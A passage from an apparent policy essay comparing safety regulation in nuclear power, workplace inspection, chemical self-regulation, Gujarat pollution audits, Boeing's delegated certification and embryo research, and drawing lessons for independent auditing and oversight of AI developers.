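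| April 1988 | The chairman retires |
| August 1988 | The NRC proposes fines of $1.25 million for the company and $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators |

INPO recognised the problem more than two years before the NRC closed the plant, but its private warnings did not change how the company ran it. The executives left only after the shutdown had begun to cost the company money, and by August 1988 it had lost more than $90 million, over seventy times the proposed fine. Rees also concludes that INPO's influence rested on the NRC's power to act if peer pressure failed. Because the files were secret, Pennsylvania's governor had to order the company and INPO to hand them over, and the company appealed.

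After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission considered a similar body for offshore drilling. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the commission's report, concluded that the oil industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, and that oversight alone would not be enough.

### Japan before and after Fukushima

Japan separated promotion from regulation much later. Its Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between the agency and the ministry. In 2008 the company that ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than the plant could withstand. The company gave the agency this figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the plant and disabled the cooling, and three reactors, all with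 Mark I containments, melted down. An inquiry appointed by Japan's parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the company.

In 2012 Japan set up the Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry and restricted its staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. Reactors had to meet new standards before they could restart. By the end of 2024, 14 had restarted, out of 54 before the Fukushima accident. The authority had by then rejected one reactor because of a possible active fault beneath it.

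This is better evidence for separation than the American reform of 1974, after which licensing went on much as before. But the accident changed Japan's safety rules and public opinion at the same time as its regulator, so independence may not explain all of the improvement. Separation can also weaken over time. In 2023 Japan moved the legal limit on a reactor's operating life from the authority's law to one that the economy ministry administers. One of the authority's five members voted against the change because no new safety finding justified it.

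### Did regulation make reactors too expensive?

Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst, found in 1981 that the real cost of building an American reactor had more than doubled during the 1970s, and he linked much of the increase to new safety requirements. When the rules changed, owners often had to alter half-built plants while paying interest on their loans. Where utilities burned coal instead, air pollution killed people whom a reactor might have saved. As with drug lag, these victims of delay are hard to identify.

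But reactors were expensive before most of these rules existed. General Electric and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on plants they sold at fixed prices in the 1960s, and utilities that built very large coal plants had similar trouble with untried designs. Results also varied widely under the same regulator. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described a plant in Washington State whose owners had stopped work after spending $2.1 billion, but noted that other nuclear plants produced reliable, cheap electricity.

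Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) attributed more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 to indirect expenses such as supervising workers. They found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. Regulation can also add to indirect expenses, for example through extra paperwork, so their figures do not show how much of the overall increase it caused. South Korea cut costs by building the same design repeatedly, but in 2012 and 2013 investigators discovered that suppliers there had forged safety certificates for reactor parts, so South Korea is a doubtful model of cheap and effective regulation.

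### Faster licensing and less independence

In June 2024 Congress passed the ADVANCE Act with support from both parties. The act required the NRC to license reactors efficiently and to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. It also reduced fees for developers of advanced reactors and made it easier for the NRC to hire specialists.

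President Trump's Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 went much further. It gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 12 months to decide whether an old one could keep running. It also required the NRC to rewrite its regulations by November 2026 and reconsider its assumption that even small doses of radiation carry some risk. When government funding lapsed in late 2025, a notice on the NRC's *ACRS 1972 Letter Reports* page listed work under the order among the critical activities that would continue.

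Reviews have become faster. In December 2025, NRC staff completed their safety evaluation of a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Wyoming. The evaluation took about 18 months, nine fewer than first scheduled. Staff did much of that work before the order, so the NRC could evidently speed up without it.

The NRC has also lost staff and some of its independence. Trump dismissed one commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, and another resigned the next month. The Financial Times reported later that year that almost 200 employees had left since January. The NRC must now send its major rules to the White House for review. A related order allows the Department of Energy to authorise privately built test reactors without an NRC licence. If a developer then seeks NRC approval to use one of these designs commercially, Executive Order 14300 directs the agency not to re-examine risks that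 the department has already addressed. The department, which promotes nuclear power, would thus settle some of the safety questions, as the AEC did before 1974.

### The nuclear analogy for AI

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Research on domestic safety rules is a fairly new part of this literature, and Hatz finds it quite optimistic about adapting methods from nuclear power and other risky industries. One proposal would require developers to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set in advance. Several works call for a single outside body to oversee AI, with its own technical experts and a system for reporting accidents and near misses. Some would let private auditors check a company's management and security while public officials carry out the most important safety tests. Hatz also says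 the nuclear model should be adapted before it is used, because AI systems are hard to interpret, technology companies control them, and people may not agree on what counts as safe.

These proposals would not be enough to prevent a failure like the AEC's, because the AEC was also a single outside body with its own experts. A government that wants its AI companies to win an international race could create the same conflict of interest by letting one office promote the industry, fund safety tests and decide which results to publish.

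An AI version of INPO would have to get direct competitors to share safety lessons. Most utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could share such lessons without helping a competitor. But some of what AI developers know about safety may also help a rival build a better product. Developers might still cooperate if they feared that one company's disaster would bring strict rules for all of them. Even then, someone would need the power to shut down a developer that ignored its peers, as the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant.

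## Inspectors, paid auditors and delegated certification at Boeing

Government inspectors, outside auditors and company employees with delegated authority may have the same training and use the same instruments, but they depend on different people for their pay and next job. Studies of factories, chemical companies and aircraft give some idea of how much this matters.

### Random inspections in California

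It is hard to measure whether inspections prevent injuries, because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint. A workplace that has just had an unusually bad year will probably have fewer injuries the next year even if nobody inspects it.

California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some of the workplaces it inspected in dangerous industries, which avoids this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces that the agency inspected with 409 similar ones that it could have picked but didn't. Injuries were about 9% lower at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of workers' compensation claims was 26% lower. The larger fall in costs suggests that inspections prevented some of the most serious injuries, though a few expensive claims can change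 this figure a lot.

Levine and his co-authors found no effect on jobs, wages, sales or credit ratings. Their sample was too small to rule out a small loss, and it included only single-plant firms. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) said that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year, which assumes that the result holds far beyond the firms he studied.

The same researchers could test that assumption when they later studied the federal agency's random inspections. The federal programme covered non-construction workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. Johnson, Levine and Toffel reported in 2023 that each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of about 9%. They also estimated that the agency could have prevented more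 than twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had used a statistical model to choose which workplaces to inspect.

### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

Government inspectors are expensive, and industries often offer to police themselves instead. American chemical manufacturers did so in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people five years earlier, and polls showed that most of the public didn't distinguish between chemical companies. The industry's trade association made its members adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

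The codes required companies to have certain procedures but did not set how much they had to reduce pollution. Each company graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. Nobody outside the company had to verify the report. The association could expel members, but in the programme's first decade it never expelled one for failing to meet the codes.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this was enough. They took the emissions that 3,606 chemical facilities had reported to the federal government between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

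Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members. One reason may be that membership makes it harder for outsiders to tell them apart from careful companies. Members did not improve faster than other firms after joining. In the simpler analyses they improved more slowly, but this difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared each firm only with its own earlier record. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme had not caused.

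Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The codes also covered more than toxic emissions. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in two papers from 2013, found that Responsible Care raised toxic pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants but cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. If both results are right, companies followed the codes where they benefited from doing so. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and draws public attention, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions and may never notice them.

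King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs penalties and informed outsiders to administer them. They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which could refer uncooperative plant operators to a government regulator. The chemical industry later moved in this direction. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports the industry's response that it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, in which King looks back on this work, cites a federal report that credits the study with a direct role in reforming Responsible Care.

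### Who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Hiring an outside auditor does not help much if the auditor has a reason to lie. The Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly pollution audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. Each factory chose its auditor, negotiated the fee and paid it. The state certified auditors and limited how many years in a row one could serve the same factory, but an auditor who reported too many violations could still expect to lose clients.

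Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 factories over two years, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. A lottery left 240 factories under the old rules and put 233 under new rules that differed in four ways.

| Change | Why it might make auditors more honest |
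| --- | --- |
| The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random | A factory could not choose a lenient auditor or reward one with next year's contract |
| A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee | A factory could not bargain over the fee, and the auditor could afford to take real measurements |
| Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon afterwards | An auditor who invented a reading could expect someone to notice |
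| In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate | Careful work paid better than careless work |

The repeat visits also showed that 59% of factories under the old rules exceeded the limit for soot and dust in chimney smoke, while auditors had reported only 7%. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met a limit. Many audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones. A lack of skill or equipment therefore can't explain most of the false reports.

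The factories' average pollution also fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation on a combined measure of air and water pollution, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. These factories risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator tended to reserve closures and electricity cutoffs for extreme violations.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show whether a regulator could get most of the benefit from, say, repeat measurements alone. It also ran in only one state, with a regulator that wanted to take part. Gujarat was convinced enough to start assigning auditors at random in 2015.

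A second experiment by the same team, published in 2018, had less encouraging results than the evidence from California. The regulator inspected a random group of Gujarat factories more than twice as often as the rest and cited them for more violations, but their average pollution did not fall significantly. The extra visits did not uncover more of the extreme polluters or lead to more of the costly penalties. These visits were assigned at random, whereas in its ordinary inspections the regulator used local knowledge to find the worst offenders.

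### How Boeing's employees certified Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new American airliner before it can carry passengers, depends on the manufacturer even more than Gujarat's regulator did. For most of its history, the FAA has authorised private individuals to do some of its checks. It originally appointed engineers one by one and dealt with them directly. Under a 2005 rule, it can authorise a whole company, which then runs its own certification unit. Boeing chose, paid and managed the members of its unit, who were supposed to represent the FAA. By the late 2010s the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about forty people oversaw their work.

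Boeing began developing the 737 MAX in 2011. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted farther forward, and they tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful.

| | Earlier design | Design after the 2016 change |
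| --- | --- | --- |
| When it acts | At high speed | Also at low speed |
| What triggers it | A steep nose angle and strong g-forces | A steep nose angle alone, as measured by one sensor |
| How far it moves the tail each time | Up to 0.6 degrees | Up to 2.5 degrees |

The tail could move less than 5 degrees in that direction, so two activations could take it close to its limit. If the sensor was faulty, MCAS could keep reactivating after the pilots had moved the tail back.

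Investigators later found that FAA test pilots knew about the change but that the engineers responsible for certifying the flight controls did not. Boeing did not send the FAA an updated safety assessment, and the FAA had by then left approval of this part of the design to Boeing's own unit. A separate FAA group, which decided what training pilots needed, agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it still believed the software activated only at high speed.

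Boeing had a strong reason to avoid extra pilot training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed time in a simulator. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group. A jury acquitted the only one who stood trial.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS on a Lion Air MAX flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. That December, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure and killed 157 people, bringing the death toll to 346. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX for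 at least twenty months.

### Warnings and the reform of 2020

Some engineers had seen parts of the problem. In 2015 a Boeing employee emailed colleagues to ask whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS dangerous. Curtis Ewbank, another Boeing engineer, said managers had rejected a system he favoured for detecting false sensor readings because of its cost and the training it might require. FAA specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables, but their managers sided with Boeing.

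Members of Boeing's certification unit were in an even weaker position than the Gujarat auditors, because reporting the truth put their careers at risk, not just one client out of several. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, cites an internal survey in which 39% of the unit's members perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.

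Relatives of the dead pushed Congress to change the system. Michael Stumo and Nadia Milleron, whose daughter Samya died on the Ethiopian flight, regularly visited congressional offices. Samya was a grandniece of Ralph Nader, who had campaigned for the car safety law of 1966. In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. It gives the FAA a say over each member of a company's certification unit, and it limits delegation for new or critical features until the FAA has reviewed the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. It also protects manufacturers' employees against retaliation and allows penalties for managers who interfere with the unit's work.

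The Act also set up an expert panel to examine how companies run these units. One member was Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer at MIT whose sister had died on the Ethiopian flight. The panel reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit but that managers could still retaliate against the unit's members. A month earlier, a fuselage panel had blown out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put back the bolts that held it in place.

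The FAA nevertheless kept delegating certification work to Boeing, and in May 2025 it renewed the company's authorisation for three years. That September it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had allegedly pressed a member of the unit to approve an aircraft that the member believed did not meet the rules. Later that month, it allowed Boeing to resume issuing the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, in alternate weeks with FAA inspectors. In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing at the government's request, over the objections of many of the families.

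### The case for delegation

In 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that without delegation the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion. It might also struggle to hire them. Brundage and colleagues point out that government agencies often can't match private salaries or keep specialists. Many of the checks are routine, and an engineer who has spent years on one aircraft's flight controls will usually know more about them than an official who sees the design for a few weeks.

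Defenders of delegation can also point to the safety record of American airlines, which flew aircraft that manufacturers had helped to certify. From February 2009 to January 2025, none of their airliners had a crash that killed more than one passenger. This is good evidence that delegation is compatible with very safe flying. However, the record excludes the two MAX crashes, because foreign airlines were operating those American-certified aircraft.

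The argument from expertise is also weaker for MCAS than for a routine part. MCAS was software that could push the plane's nose down based on a reading from one sensor. The FAA would not have needed thousands of new employees to examine it more closely, but it did need to know what the software could do. An international team of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA's technical staff would probably have required a special review if they had been fully aware of the details.

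A regulator could therefore keep delegating familiar work while having its own staff review new and dangerous features, as the 2020 law tries to do. The Gujarat results suggest that another inexpensive improvement would be for FAA engineers to repeat a random sample of the checks that Boeing's unit had approved. The unit's members would then know that an official might review any of their decisions.

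### Independent auditors for AI

Governments have the same problem with AI developers, who know far more about their systems than any official does. Brundage and colleagues propose giving private auditors access to confidential information so they can check both a developer's safety claims and its actual practices. They define four levels of assurance, based on how much confidence an audit can justify. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

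| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | One AI system, mostly from the outside, and some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Several months | Important systems in more depth, internal records and staff | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
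| 3 | Several years | All models, decisions and relevant staff | Fraud that compromises the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything above, plus the computer hardware and short-notice visits to sites | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The January 2026 proposal recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Auditors had already carried out a few level 1 assessments when it appeared. Level 3 would be possible in early 2027 at best, and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

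The proposal also addresses a problem much like the one that hid the danger of MCAS. An auditor's correct findings about a system can be wrong for the version people use, because the developer has since changed a filter or given the model new tools. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the facts behind them change. Under such a rule, Boeing's 2016 redesign would have automatically cancelled the earlier safety assessment.

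The proposal's rules on independence draw on financial auditing. Before the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so an honest audit could have cost Andersen both fees. A lead auditor could not own shares in the developer. Audit firms would have to keep consulting separate and avoid depending on one client for much of their income. People moving between developers and auditors would face a waiting period, although the shortage of experts might require exceptions.

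Gujarat already had such rules, including limits on how long an auditor could serve one factory, but auditors still invented readings. Changing who chose, paid and checked the auditors improved the audits. The proposal covers some of these points more fully than others.

| Change in Gujarat | Closest provision in *Frontier AI Auditing* |
| --- | --- |
| Random assignment | Standard contracts to discourage developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and independently selected teams at level 4 |
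| Payment from a central pool | Payment by someone other than the developer at level 3, with no fixed answer for levels 1 and 2 |
| Repeat measurements | An oversight body that could have a second auditor redo an audit |
| Higher pay for accuracy | None, though pay may not depend on whether the findings are favourable |

Brundage and colleagues cite the Gujarat study as one of the few tests of other ways to pay auditors. They list several options, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator and a levy on the industry, but do not choose one. They ask for more research and for progress by the end of 2026. The strictest rule on payment applies to a kind of audit that nobody can yet carry out, while the developer may still choose and pay for the audits available now. Illinois has already passed a law requiring audits, so this gap may soon matter in practice.

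Some of the people who wrote the proposal work for organisations that could sell such audits, so they have an interest in the market they describe. That doesn't make their argument wrong, and they also call for a public body that could inspect auditors and withdraw their accreditation.

Paying auditors from a central pool would also help less with AI than it did in Gujarat. AI developers currently give evaluators access voluntarily, so an auditor who publishes an embarrassing report may lose access to the next model even if someone else pays the fee. To be independent, auditors would need a legal right of access as well as independent funding. Assigning them at random would be harder too, because only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in testing frontier AI for safety, and some of them own shares in the companies they would examine.

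The repeat measurements may be the hardest part to copy for AI audits. An engineer in Gujarat could test the same chimney again and compare the two readings. When two AI auditors disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, one of them may be lenient, or they may have used different prompts. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Until researchers develop tests on which competent auditors usually agree, an oversight body will struggle to prove that an auditor has been dishonest.

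## Genetic engineering and embryo research

In the 1970s and 1980s, some biologists asked for limits on their own work before any accident had happened, which boiler owners and carmakers rarely did. American researchers paused their gene-splicing experiments and helped write safety rules, which the government agency that funded their work then enforced. British embryologists faced a possible ban and campaigned for a licensing authority backed by criminal law.

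### Berg's letter and the Asilomar meeting

At a summer course in 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described an experiment that she and Berg were planning. They wanted to join DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. Robert Pollack, an instructor, telephoned Berg to object that the bacteria might copy and spread harmful genes. Berg dropped the experiment, according to Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*.

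By 1973 biologists had an easier way to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. In July 1974 Berg and a small group of colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments until they understood the hazards. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to set up a committee to write guidelines. In February 1975 about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk.

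Cook-Deegan knows of no violation of this voluntary pause. But the pause was an easy test of self-restraint because it was short, it covered few experiments, and the small number of scientists who could do them had reason to expect rules soon.

### Two kinds of containment

The NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) banned the experiments that seemed most dangerous and required one of four levels of physical containment for the rest, with stronger containment for riskier experiments.

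| Level | Main precautions |
| --- | --- |
| P1 | Ordinary good practice for handling bacteria |
| P2 | Restricted entry, and safety cabinets for work that could release droplets |
| P3 | Lower air pressure inside the laboratory, so that air flows in rather than out |
| P4 | Sealed cabinets, airlocks and a shower on the way out |

Time's *Doomsday* reports that putting harmless bacterial genes into the common gut bacterium *E. coli* required only P1 containment, while work with animal tumour viruses required P4.

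The guidelines also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria that would struggle to live outside the laboratory. At the EK2 level, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive in the wild. The effects of the two barriers multiply. If one bacterium in a million escaped the laboratory, and one in 100 million of those survived, only one in 100 trillion would both escape and survive.

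An NIH advisory committee recommended precautions for each type of genetic engineering experiment, and a local committee at each university checked proposals and laboratories. NIH could withdraw funding from researchers who broke the rules. Companies that took no NIH money could legally ignore the rules, though many followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on this research within a few years, but none passed. Vermeer considers this model as an option for AI. It would bind a smaller share of AI research, because AI companies pay for most of their own research.

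### Breaking the rules

Early in 1977 two young researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat genes using a carrier molecule that the advisory committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified. They apparently didn't know at first that approval and certification were different. Their laboratory learned of the mistake in February, destroyed the insulin clones in March, and repeated the work with a certified carrier. In May its directors announced the insulin result without mentioning the breach, which became public only when a *Science* reporter wrote about it in September. NIH took no further action, and the first carrier was later found to be safer than its certified replacement.

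NIH was harder on Charles Thomas of Harvard, an outspoken critic of the guidelines. It suspended his recombinant DNA funding for five months because a document was missing from its files, then concluded that his laboratory had followed the rules.

Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), deliberately broke the rules. In May 1979 he asked a university committee for permission to try gene therapy on patients with sickle cell disease. The committee had not decided by July 1980, when he treated two patients with thalassaemia, another inherited blood disease, in Israel and Italy. The Israeli review committee had asked whether the plan fell under the NIH guidelines, and it approved a version without recombinant DNA. Cline used recombinant DNA anyway and told the Israeli doctors by telephone after he got home. The UCLA committee then rejected his original proposal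 because it wanted more experiments on mice first.

In January 1982 NIH withheld $162,283 from one of Cline's grants and attached conditions to the others, according to the Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340 (1982)*. Cline also resigned as head of his division. Cook-Deegan calls the punishment swift and fair, but it came eighteen months after the experiments. It may still have deterred others. The Los Angeles Times' *More Labs Than Patients* reported that, years later, gene therapists were still afraid of repeating Cline's mistake.

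### The Cambridge ordinance

Harvard's plan for a new recombinant DNA laboratory alarmed some Harvard professors and some residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts. In July 1976 the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and for a citizens' review board, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The city manager chose not to fill the board with supporters and opponents of the research.

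The eight-person board met twice a week that autumn. *We've Been Here Before*, by Aidinoff and Kaiser, describes how scientists explained their experiments to people outside the field and how the board held public debates between advocates of competing safety rules. The board recommended letting the research go ahead, with more precautions than NIH required.

In February 1977 the Cambridge city council unanimously passed the *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology*. It made the NIH guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, including those of private companies. A city committee would review proposals and visit laboratories. All P3 experiments had to use bacteria that met at least the EK2 standard, and the city banned experiments that needed stronger containment than P3. Laboratories also had to investigate unusual illnesses among their workers. The city could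 fine a violator $200 a day, which a company could easily afford, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory.

Harvard wanted uniform federal rules because of its friction with the city, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* (McKibben, 1980) reported that the council revived the board in 1980 to consider commercial manufacturing. Cambridge later became one of the world's leading centres of biotechnology, which Aidinoff and Kaiser attribute to the clear rules and the public trust they earned. Harvard and MIT would probably have attracted companies anyway, but the ordinance evidently did not drive companies away.

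### The Warnock Committee and the 14-day limit

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), Louise Brown, was born in England in 1978. No law regulated research on human embryos in the laboratory. In 1982 the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock to advise on fertility treatment and embryo research. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist, was its most senior scientist and explained the biology to the other members.

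The Warnock committee spent its whole meeting on 9 November 1983 on embryo research. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) reconstructs the discussion from government files, although nobody has found the paper that McLaren wrote for the meeting. The members settled on the primitive streak, a line of cells that appears at about fifteen days and marks where the body will form. Before then, an embryo can still split into twins, so some people argued that it was not yet an individual.

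Biology could not settle whether this made research acceptable, and seven of the committee's sixteen members dissented on some part of the question. Warnock wanted a limit set in days because a stage of development would be open to interpretation, according to the Science Museum's *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab?*. She later said that the law got through Parliament only because of the fixed number. An inspector could also check a limit in days against laboratory records.

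The committee's 1984 report recommended allowing research on embryos up to 14 days after fertilisation, but only with a licence from a new public authority. It also recommended making unlicensed research a crime.

### Why embryologists wanted a regulator

In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 to give a second reading to Enoch Powell's bill, which would have banned all embryo research. Peter Braude, a Cambridge clinician whose five-year research programme would have become illegal, organised scientists to brief politicians. They helped sympathetic members prepare amendments through the night, and the bill eventually ran out of time, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?*.

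The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected clinics and laboratories but had no legal power over anyone who refused to cooperate. The Spectator (1986) complained that the professions had rushed into a gap that Parliament should have filled. According to Hansard, a speaker in the Commons pointed out in 1990 that a researcher could legally try to clone a person, and that only voluntary restraint prevented this.

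For embryologists, a regulator with legal force was therefore much better than the likely alternative. One reckless colleague could have revived the campaign for a ban, just as one reactor accident could have ruined every nuclear utility. A licence would also show the public that someone outside the profession had checked the work, and would protect researchers who followed its terms.

The scientists joined patients and disability charities in a campaign group called Progress. They emphasised that embryo research could lead to preimplantation genetic diagnosis (PGD), a test that lets couples at risk of passing on a serious disease choose an unaffected embryo. In one 1985 poll, support for research rose from 32% to 51% when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* found that scientists became much more optimistic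 about the test once their research was under threat. McLaren, for example, submitted a pessimistic review of it in July 1984 but wrote the following March that the means were almost at hand. She was roughly right, as doctors in London announced the first pregnancies after PGD in time for the 1990 debates. But the episode shows why legislators should be careful with forecasts from researchers whose work depends on the vote.

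The 1990 Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses and inspects fertility clinics and embryo research. Creating or using an embryo without a licence can bring up to two years in prison, and keeping one past the limit can bring up to ten years. The Act also prevented doctors and embryo researchers from controlling the authority by barring them from chairing it and limiting them to fewer than half of its other members.

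### Did the limits work?

Nobody is known to have fallen ill from the gene-splicing hazards that Berg's group feared. This doesn't prove that containment prevented an accident, because there may have been little danger to contain. Researchers soon found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978, lowering the required containment for many experiments. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, adds that federal drug and environmental rules later brought private companies into compliance.

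NIH could change its guidelines after publishing a proposal and holding a public meeting, while changing a statute usually takes another vote. The British system is therefore slower to change than the American guidelines were, but Parliament has been willing to change it. Cook-Deegan warned in the 1990s that laws against inherited genetic changes could block a way for women to avoid passing on diseases of the mitochondria, small structures in the cell with their own DNA. In this treatment, the child gets its mitochondria from a donor's egg. Britain's Parliament had to approve the treatment specifically, and did so in 2015. In 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born after it.

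Critics say Asilomar left a public question to scientists. Almost all the participants worked in the life sciences, and the organisers kept germ warfare and the ethics of altering people off the agenda. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing by experts is never enough, but Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016) argue in *Self-Regulation of Science* that the first NIH guidelines show scientists can regulate themselves. The guidelines seem to me weak evidence of this, because NIH controlled the researchers' funding.

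The Warnock Committee was broader but not fully open either. It considered 695 letters and submissions from the public but never published them or explained how they affected its advice, according to *A 14-day limit for bioethics*. The HFEA also has little power to stop clinics from selling unproven extra treatments, a gap that speakers complained about in a June 2026 debate, according to Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation*.

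### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed to it. They had no power to inspect a clinic or punish anyone. Chinese health ministry rules forbade such pregnancies but set no criminal penalty.

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known about his plans, and some had advised against them, but none had made them public. A Chinese court later found that he had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. In 2021 China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

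The summit's statement gave other scientists a reason to condemn He, but it did not stop him. Under British law, he would have needed a licence to edit the embryos, and anyone who placed one in a womb would have risked ten years in prison. But a researcher can deceive inspectors, or go abroad as Cline did. Diena.lt's *Genetiškai redaguoti kūdikiai* reported in 2026 that about 70 countries ban pregnancies from edited embryos, and that two teams had edited embryos much more precisely than earlier methods allowed. If the technique becomes safer, more people will want to use it, and these bans will be harder to maintain.

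### Beyond 14 days

For decades the 14-day rule had little effect on research, because nobody could keep an embryo alive that long in a dish. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for about 13 days and stopped because of the rule. The HFEA has since recommended letting researchers apply, case by case, to continue to 28 days (Progress Educational Trust, *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*). Supporters hope to learn more about miscarriage and congenital disorders. Opponents can reply that a limit does little to restrict research if regulators extend it whenever scientists become able to exceed it.

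Only Parliament can change the UK's 14-day limit on embryo research. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British research body, has been reviewing the limit and consulting the public. Its report was expected in autumn 2026, according to the HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 May 2026* (2026). The Dutch Senate voted 38–35 in November 2026 to let scientists create embryos for research but kept the 14-day limit, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026).

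The rule also doesn't cover embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells and which increasingly resemble real embryos. British researchers and ethicists published a voluntary code for them in 2024, much as the professions had set up their own licensing authority before the 1990 Act.

### DNA orders and dangerous pathogens

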